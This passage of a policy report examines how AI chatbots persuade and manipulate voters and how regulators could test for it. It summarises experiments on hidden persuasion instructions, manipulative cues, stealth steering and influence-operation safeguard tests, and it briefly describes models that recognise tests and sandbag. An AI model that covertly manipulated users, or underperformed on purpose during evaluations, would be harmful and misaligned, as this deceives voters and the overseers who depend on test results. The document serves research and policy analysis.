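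A rule requiring accurate claims would do more where one side is factually wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0.

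Requiring accuracy therefore weakened the misleading chatbot far more than the honest one. A cap on persuasiveness could not do this, and a ten-point cap would have banned the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories. Under the accuracy instruction, the misleading chatbot still moved people by 4.6 points even though only about 6% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, so a chatbot can mislead people with mostly true statements, as the rail chatbot does.

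In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts. A law that punished every inaccuracy, whatever the campaign intended, would probably penalize right-leaning campaigns more than left-leaning ones.

### What labels and warnings do

Experiments published in 2026 lend some support to a concealment test. They suggest that people discount a message when a notice reveals something they hadn't already guessed about what is behind it.

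Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, which is roughly what EU law has required since August 2026. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to persuade them and hide that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

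The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been. A label might still matter to someone who thinks she is texting a neighbour, but this experiment did not test that.

A generic warning seems to work about as well as a specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice saying that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that the answers may be one-sided. The notice reduced opinion change by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. A law could therefore prescribe one standard text, and an inspector would only have to check that it appeared on the screen.

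Warnings about bias can also make people discount a truthful chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and had it correct 2,144 Americans on economic questions where their views differed from those of most economists. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%. A politician who calls every chatbot partisan can produce this effect without any law.

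None of these experiments tested the remedy most relevant to the rail chatbot, a line naming the company that pays for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr come closest. All their participants knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and those who learned nothing more about its purpose still moved by about 13 points. A drafter who wants disclosure to reduce persuasion should require the chatbot to state its purpose as well as its sponsor. Even then, the notice may protect people less as they get used to it.

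### AI against human persuaders

The ban on superhuman persuasion suggested in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would need a fair comparison between AI and human experts, which is hard to arrange.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the question with one of four AI chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. The chatbots' lead was larger on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points against 5.9, but a technical fault had left that video blank, so the researchers took its figure from an earlier study and adjusted it.

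This comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money. It is a weaker measure of persuasive skill, because a seven-turn conversation takes far longer than a one-minute video and lets the AI answer objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much fairer test in their 2026 study by having people and AI hold the same kind of text conversation. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 people, and the best 87 moved opinion by 7.2 points. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI beat them by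 4.6 points.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to about four points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with them, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

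By this measure, AI models already on sale in 2025 and 2026 exceed human experts at persuasion by text. A ban based on ability alone would therefore cover the general-purpose assistants people use for homework and cooking. The Red Lines example avoids this by also requiring that somebody use the system to manipulate large populations. Whether that ban applies would then depend almost entirely on how "manipulate" is defined, because the comparison with experts would no longer separate one leading model from another.

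The slowed-down AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public, and an operator can run thousands of slow conversations at once. A law limiting how much a political chatbot may write could therefore still allow persuasion on a large scale, and it would deprive voters who want a long answer. Text messages are already short, so campaign texting bots may have no advantage over a champion debater even without such a law.

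### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale is a poor guide to that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked with AI models about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, they had to leave the survey for another website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely.

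The researchers then asked whether the set-ups that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.05 across the 15 set-ups of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second. With so few set-ups, the researchers could have missed a moderate link.

The results for individual strategies strengthen the case. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A model free to mix all the methods did best, at 23.7 points.

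Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Similarly, a chatbot could change an election result by getting one party's supporters to vote, or by persuading the other party's supporters to stay home, without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. An effect test based on opinion surveys would not detect this effect.

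A drafter could measure actions instead, but the actions in these studies took little effort, such as signing a petition, which takes a minute. In the study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody in these experiments cast a vote, and because ballots are secret, a regulator would have to rely on what people said about how they voted.

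All eight strategies in the petition results worked, and the gap between the best and the worst was only 7.5 percentage points. A law that banned techniques such as emotional appeals or pressure to commit would leave a campaign with other methods that work nearly as well. Banning a method would therefore barely reduce the number of people a chatbot moves to act, so the case for a ban has to rest on what is wrong with the method itself. How often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics is a separate measurement from how far it moves people.

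All these figures also apply only if the conversation takes place. The researchers paid people to talk about politics with a machine, but outside a survey most people can end the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that worked its arguments unannounced into people's everyday use. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

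## Estimating the effect on a whole electorate

A chatbot that moves people by ten points in an experiment will move an election by less, because most voters will never talk to it and the effect on those who do will have partly faded by polling day. A regulator estimating its influence on an election therefore has to know how many voters it reached and how much of the effect lasted. Both are harder to establish than the effect of a single conversation.

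### The basic sum

A rough estimate takes one multiplication:

change in vote share ≈ share of voters exposed × effect per exposed voter × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

Suppose 200,000 people vote in the rail referendum, and 10,000 of them, or 5%, have talked with the construction firm's chatbot. Each conversation raised the chance of a yes vote by 10 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasted until the vote. The yes share then rises by 0.05 × 10 × ⅓, or about 0.17 percentage points, which is about 330 votes.

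A voter who switches from no to yes changes the margin between the two sides by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. So 330 switchers change the margin by 660 votes. Someone who votes yes but would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by only one vote.

This estimate assumes that real voters respond like paid survey participants, and they probably don't. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video's effect in a survey would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Nobody knows whether chatbots' effects would shrink by the same proportion. If they did, the firm's 330 votes would fall to between about 3 and 200.

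The sum also ignores the other side. If opponents of the line run their own chatbot, the two will partly cancel out.

### How many voters ask chatbots about elections

Exposure is how many people receive a persuasive message and how often. Chatbots have a large potential audience. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

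Far fewer people use chatbots to follow an election. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterms. In it, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Most of them wanted to know candidates' positions or to check something they had heard. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, adds that 40% of this group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

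The 8% may understate exposure to AI answers. A Change Research poll in May, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The pollsters expected many more to see AI summaries in Google searches, and those people may not think of themselves as using a chatbot.

Records of actual conversations give much smaller figures. Anthropic classified 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation, according to the results cited by Velez and colleagues. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, analysed earlier Anthropic data from April and May. It found that politics and public records made up about half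 a percent of US conversations, and that only 3% of the conversations in that category ended in advice.

These figures are compatible with Pew's, because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. A woman who asks about her ballot once, among 200 conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, counts toward Pew's 8% but adds very little to Anthropic's total. Claude's users may also differ from other voters. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only about 4% of US adults used Claude in a given week in April 2026.

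Interest in politics rises when people have an election to vote in. In eight states that held primaries in May, politics grew from about 0.4% of Claude conversations in April to 0.5% in May, while its share barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems also warns against dismissing a small share. Facebook's executives used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw, but many people still thought the site could affect elections.

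Most people who ask a chatbot about an election are using one that nobody has set up to persuade them. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong before the midterms, but such answers are weak evidence of covert steering.

Suppose, though, that a company secretly used its chatbot to favour one party, and that the chatbot served a quarter of Pew's 8%, or 2% of adults. If the chatbot moved each of them by 10 points and none of the effect faded, it would shift the vote by 0.2 points. To move people that far, the chatbot would have to argue as hard as those in survey experiments, and its users would probably notice.

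### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that argues more discreetly. They built their own service, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

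In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. In the stealth group of 1,422, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs or taxes. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot, without the instruction. The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

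The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. They also paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

Even so, the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it do so. The researchers then showed everyone an economic news story and suggested economic topics to talk about, and by the end the figure had reached 60%.

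Over the eight weeks, stealth moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. The researchers also treated one question, on paying every adult about $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Stealth shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point shift away from the chatbot's side to a 3.7-point shift towards it.

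Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the argument because they were in the stealth group, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but their views shifted no more. This is probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

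On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased than the control group did, and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company caught steering its chatbot could lose customers. That is plausible, but the stealth group trusted the service as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages, so the experiment doesn't show anyone leaving.

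A company could have a larger or smaller effect than this result suggests. The choice of issue, the payments and the suggested topics all made persuasion easier than it would be in a heated election between well-known candidates. But the researchers gave the chatbot only a mild instruction, and did not train it to persuade or give it slanted sources. Participants had used it for only a month, and the consent form had told them they might see persuasive material. A company that users had trusted for years, and that had no duty to warn them, might persuade more effectively. The effect was already so small that the researchers dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

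The one-point figure is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including people who never heard the argument. Multiplying it by the share of voters who use the steered chatbot therefore gives the effect on an election. If 30% of voters used it, the vote share would shift by 0.3 points and the margin by 0.6. Even that estimate is too high for a company that favoured one party, because this chatbot always argued against the user's own view, while many of the company's users would already support its party.

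### What it costs to start a conversation

In the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Survey experiments get people to receive the message by paying them to take part. A campaign also has to pay to reach voters, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much.

For ordinary advertising, they started from a video that still had an effect of about 5 percentage points five weeks after survey participants watched it. They assumed only 1% of this effect would carry over to real life, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 viewers. At about 5 cents per viewing, each new supporter costs about $100.

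To estimate the cost of a chatbot conversation, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. The ads cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a paid survey website, lowered it to $48.

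Chatbots look cheaper on these figures only because the researchers cut the advertisement's effect by 99% but did not reduce the chatbot's. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. If they had assumed that 14% of the advertisement's effect remained, which was the experts' median estimate, each supporter it won would have cost about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost per supporter to roughly $340 to $530.

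The 2025 estimate used models that were about as persuasive as the videos, but in later experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive on immigration. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per supporter would fall by about a third. Choosing a different discount changes the cost much more, so the claim that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising is a poor basis for a law.

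The recruitment figures are more useful because the researchers observed them directly. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (about 0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to half of all American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The number of votes is about 0.04% of the number of people who would see the advertisement.

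Campaign texting starts conversations at about the same rate, according to Vector Political's figures. Campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so automated replies could reach many people even at such low rates.

### Why exposure matters more than persuasiveness

In the basic calculation, doubling the audience changes the result as much as doubling the effect per person. But a campaign has far more room to increase its audience. By the estimates in the 2025 *Science* study, the most persuasive set-up is only about 70% more persuasive than the average one, while reaching 10% of voters instead of 1% multiplies the total effect by ten.

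This is the main argument of people who think the danger is overstated. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, dismisses the idea that persuasive AI is about to skew election results, writing that it "isn't even close". He worries more that AI will erode trust in institutions. On present evidence he is probably right about large elections. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because exposure can change quickly. Chatbot use rose by about half in two years, and a search engine that puts an AI answer above its results reaches people who never chose to open a chatbot.

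It is also unclear whether people who seek out political answers are easy to influence. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged users, whose opinions are the hardest to change. A commenter on the Free Systems article argued instead that people ask about things they haven't made up their minds on, so an answer might influence them more than an advertisement they didn't ask for. Both could be true of the same person, who may be certain about the presidency but undecided about the county council.

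Exposure is also useful to a drafter because it can be counted. An operator's records show how many people its chatbot talked to and for how long, and an official can check those numbers without estimating what people would have believed without the chatbot.

### What earlier campaign experiments found

Researchers have been testing persuasion by humans in real campaigns for decades, and have mostly found little effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, calls and other contact on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

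Advertising has a slightly larger effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political advertisements for a 2020 paper and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. Velez and colleagues compare their own result with this one. In their study, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved views of basic income by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, roughly as much as an advertisement changes a candidate's popularity.

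These studies give a reason to expect chatbots to have little effect in a general election, where most people simply vote for their party. They are weaker evidence about a referendum on a rail line, where there may be no party to follow. The canvassers and advertisements in the studies also did not answer each objection with more facts, as persuasive chatbots do. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because Kalla is an author of the campaign-contact study, the cost estimates and the stealth experiment. That is no reason to doubt any of the three, but it would be good for another team to repeat the stealth experiment.

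### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

Suppose a regulator wants to prove that the rail chatbot shifted the vote by one percentage point. The best method is a randomized experiment with enough people that chance differences between the groups don't hide a real effect.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then about

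n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ is the share voting yes without the chatbot, p₂ is the share voting yes with it, and d is the difference between them. The constant 7.85 comes from the two error rates. If the chatbot raises the yes vote from 50% to 51%, d is 0.01 and each group needs about 39,200 people. For a shift of 0.3 points, each group needs about 436,000.

Halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares d. Detecting a ten-point shift takes only about 385 people per group, so survey experiments detect large effects easily. But the *Science* study, with 76,977 participants, would have fallen just short of the 78,400 needed to detect a one-point shift in a single comparison.

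The stealth experiment was far too small to detect a one-point shift. With 2,566 final respondents, the researchers could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 3.8 points on the yes-or-no question, even after adjusting for what people thought beforehand to make the experiment more precise. With the same adjustment, detecting a one-point shift would have taken about 37,000 people in total.

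Recruiting enough participants would also be difficult. Velez and colleagues sent nearly five million invitations to recruit 3,160 participants. At that rate, an experiment able to detect a 0.3-point shift would need about 1.4 billion invitations, or four for every person in the United States.

A large AI company could solve the recruitment problem by randomly varying the answers that millions of its users receive. In the United States, electoral rolls record who voted, so the company, or a regulator with its data, could check whether a chatbot had kept users from voting. The rolls don't record whom people voted for, so the only way to find that out would be to ask them.

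### Why the result itself doesn't help

A regulator can't replace the experiment with the vote count, because the count doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If yes wins the rail referendum by 51% to 49%, the chatbot could have moved the vote by a point, but so could the weather, a late scandal or a rise in train fares.

Opinion polls are too imprecise to fill the gap. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, even if the sample is random and everyone answers honestly. If the last poll before the vote had yes at 49% and the count gave it 51%, the difference would be within that margin.

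Comparing places works better in principle. Free Systems could estimate how much a primary increases political use of Claude because some states voted in May and others voted later. But a company that steers its chatbot would normally do so everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable because people choose whether to use the chatbot, so the two groups may already differ in ways that random assignment would have balanced.

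An effect test that requires proof that manipulation changed the result would therefore almost never lead to a conviction. A court asked to annul an election faces the same lack of evidence.

The legal test could instead be whether the influence was likely to change votes by a stated amount. A regulator could then use the basic sum, but the firm's lawyers would dispute every number in it except perhaps the count of users. The experts' estimates for video advertising range from 1% to 60%, so two honest witnesses could give answers that differ by a factor of 60, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them.

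### Close races

Small shifts can still decide elections. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters had switched, he would have lost. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points and a third of that effect lasted, switching those 269 votes would take about 8,100 conversations with the right voters. Vector Political alone reported more than twice that many conversations in roughly the first half of 2026, although it spread them over many contests and such bots mostly listen.

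The figure of 8,100 is optimistic. If only 14% of the survey effect carried over to real life, it would rise to about 58,000. The operator would also have had to know in advance that Florida would be so close, unless conversations were cheap enough to hold in every state that might be close. Local contests are easier to sway because they have fewer voters and less competing news. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

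This is a good reason to care about small effects, but it doesn't make the effect test workable. In Florida, a single well-placed advertisement or a busload of canvassers might have moved 269 votes. A law against any influence large enough to decide a very close race would forbid most campaigning, while a higher threshold would miss the cases that worry people. If a construction firm hides behind a chatbot to win a referendum, the regulator is better off proving that the firm hid its role and how many voters the chatbot talked to.

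## Testing a model for manipulative conduct

Showing that the rail chatbot played on voters' fears is easier than showing that it changed the vote, because an official can read what the chatbot wrote. The hard parts are agreeing on which replies count as manipulative and knowing whether replies collected in a test resemble the ones voters will get.

### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative methods. To measure it, researchers collect the model's replies, and a person or a second AI checks each one against a list of these methods. Efficacy is how much people change what they believe or do after talking with the model. Measuring it requires a randomized experiment.

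Measuring propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative methods, takes a much smaller sample than measuring effects. If a judge marks 1,000 replies and finds manipulative methods in 9% of them, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, or somewhat more because replies from the same conversation tend to be alike. Detecting a one-point shift in a vote takes about 78,000 people. However, the largest study of the link between methods and effects gives reason to doubt that a regulator could infer the effects from a count of methods.

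### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

In the policy experiments, 3,603 people rated a proposal from 0 to 100, such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One group read cards that argued for one side. The other two had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to win them over to one side. For one of these groups, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative methods. For the other, they did not specify any methods and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

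The researchers looked for eight methods, which they call cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", such as unfairly blaming a group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the sources around them, such as the news
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge checked every reply in the policy experiments for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal.

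Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. They could also sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit that supported their view. The researchers had invented the non-profits and barred participants from leaving the browser window to look anything up.

| Public policy experiments | Instructions to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
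| People on the other side who switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Other people whose view grew much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated to the promoted side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of the chatbot outperformed the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on any of the four outcomes.

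The manipulative methods may still have added a few points that the study missed. Each group had only a little over 500 people who started on the other side, and groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. But the effect clearly came nowhere near tripling, even though the rate of cues more than tripled.

Results in the other subjects were more mixed. In the health experiments, people chose between two fictitious supplements. Of those who initially preferred the one the model was not promoting, 55% switched after talking with the manipulative version, 41% after talking with the version that had only a hidden goal, and 46% after reading cards. Here the instructions to manipulate did make a significant difference. One possible reason is that the version with only a hidden goal was dull. Participants rated it 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, against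 3.3 for the manipulative version. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health made it less engaging. In finance, the instructions made a significant difference to one of the four outcomes.

A regulator can't test a model on investment advice and assume the result holds for elections. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, draws the same conclusion. The company has released the materials so that others can run the experiments, and a regulator could use them to test a model on the issues in an actual campaign.

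### What the results mean for a technique test

The rate of cues is decent evidence of how someone set up a chatbot but poor evidence of how many minds it changed. The construction firm could give the rail chatbot a goal, tell it to stay truthful, and expect nearly the same effect on voters with less than a third of the cues. If a technique test were the only rule, the firm's lawyers would recommend doing this. But both versions of Gemini hid their goal, so a concealment test that required chatbots to state their purpose would have caught both.

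The results also don't show which cues lawmakers should worry about most. People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's sources. No cue was linked to signing or donating. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

A law that punished every manipulative cue would be too strict, because a deployer could break it every day even after instructing its model not to deceive anyone. Gemini used such cues in 8.8% of its replies when given that instruction. If the cues occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

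A drafter could instead set a permitted rate of manipulation, or forbid the instruction to manipulate. The second option is more practical in that a regulator who obtains the text of the instruction doesn't have to count instances of manipulation. However, an official applying Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would also have to show that significant harm is likely. No experiment of this kind can show that directly, because researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm.

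### Who decides what counts as a cue

Akbulut and colleagues checked their AI judge more carefully than most researchers do. They gathered 5,401 human annotations on 499 replies. The judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that outside professors had labelled.

They also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge's accuracy on these fell to 57.3%, little better than chance. The set leaves out obviously innocent replies, so the judge's error rate on ordinary conversations should be much lower. In simulated conversations where Gemini was asked only to help someone reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. But a defendant's lawyers would contest borderline replies like those in the harder set.

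Human markers may not do better. Experts relabelled a small sample, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than laypeople are. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low agreement, and a court would be unwise to base a fine on it.

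The definitions are partly responsible. In this study, an appeal to fear means stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so someone marking a reply about a hospital closure has to decide how dangerous the closure is. The definition of false urgency includes pressuring people by emphasising a limited timeframe. Read literally, it could cover a bot that urges someone to vote because the polls close in two hours, even if they do. A legal list would need narrower entries that an official can check, such as "states a deadline that does not exist".

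### Simulated users and other countries

Recruiting thousands of people to test every new model is slow, so testers often have a second AI play the user. Akbulut and colleagues did this too, giving the simulated users different levels of knowledge and stubbornness. The judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal.

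Simulated users therefore ranked the two versions correctly, but the rates were more than double those with real people. That is good enough for comparing two models but would be a serious problem for a law with a fixed limit. If the limit were 10%, Gemini with a hidden goal would pass a test with real people and fail one with simulated people.

Results may not carry over between countries either. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The UK and the US differed from each other less often. Indian participants in the policy experiments were more willing to sign and donate, although fewer strengthened their beliefs.

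This is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the researchers pooled the chatbot and card groups for these comparisons, and the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to persuasion of any kind. They also tested different policies in each country, and Indians who discussed farm subsidies might have reacted differently to public broadcasting. Still, nobody has shown that an American result holds in India, so a regulator there should not assume that it does.

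King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments covered only text, and Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images next. The audio research would be relevant to the AI agents that Republican operatives expect will phone voters.

### Whether a model will help someone else manipulate

Gemini was trying to influence the person it was talking to. A campaign might instead ask a model to write messages for other people or to run a covert network. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes three tests of whether its Claude models will help with such requests.

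The first test used 600 requests. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The legitimate half matters because a model could score perfectly on the harmful half by refusing to discuss politics at all. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

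The second test simulated longer conversations in which a user sets up an influence operation step by step, with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Those are good scores, but an operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an operator who made ten attempts would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also monitors its models in use, which should catch some persistent users.

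In the third test, Anthropic checked whether a model could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic says the models would still need substantial human direction.

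The models could do much of the work but mostly refused. These refusals protect voters only while the safeguards are in place. Users of open-weight models can try to remove them, so for those models a regulator should look at the score from tests run without safeguards.

These scores also measure compliance with Anthropic's own rules. OpenAI's rules on campaigning are stricter, so the same reply could pass at one company and fail at the other. To compare companies, a regulator would need one set of requests and one marking scheme, both based on the law.

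### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real voters. In a test of ability, it may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is researching, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts it as a form of deception.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using realistic material. Anthropic, for example, based its 600 test requests on how people talk to Claude about elections. But even a model that behaves the same in and out of tests can pass and then receive new instructions from its operator months later. Test results therefore need to be backed up by checks on live conversations.

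### What would make a company act

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved their frameworks in opposite directions on manipulation.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

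An alert threshold below the critical level is meant to give early warning. If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which may only reset the threshold if the model still seems far away. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it to the public only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, based partly on a safety case (a written argument that the safeguards are good enough).

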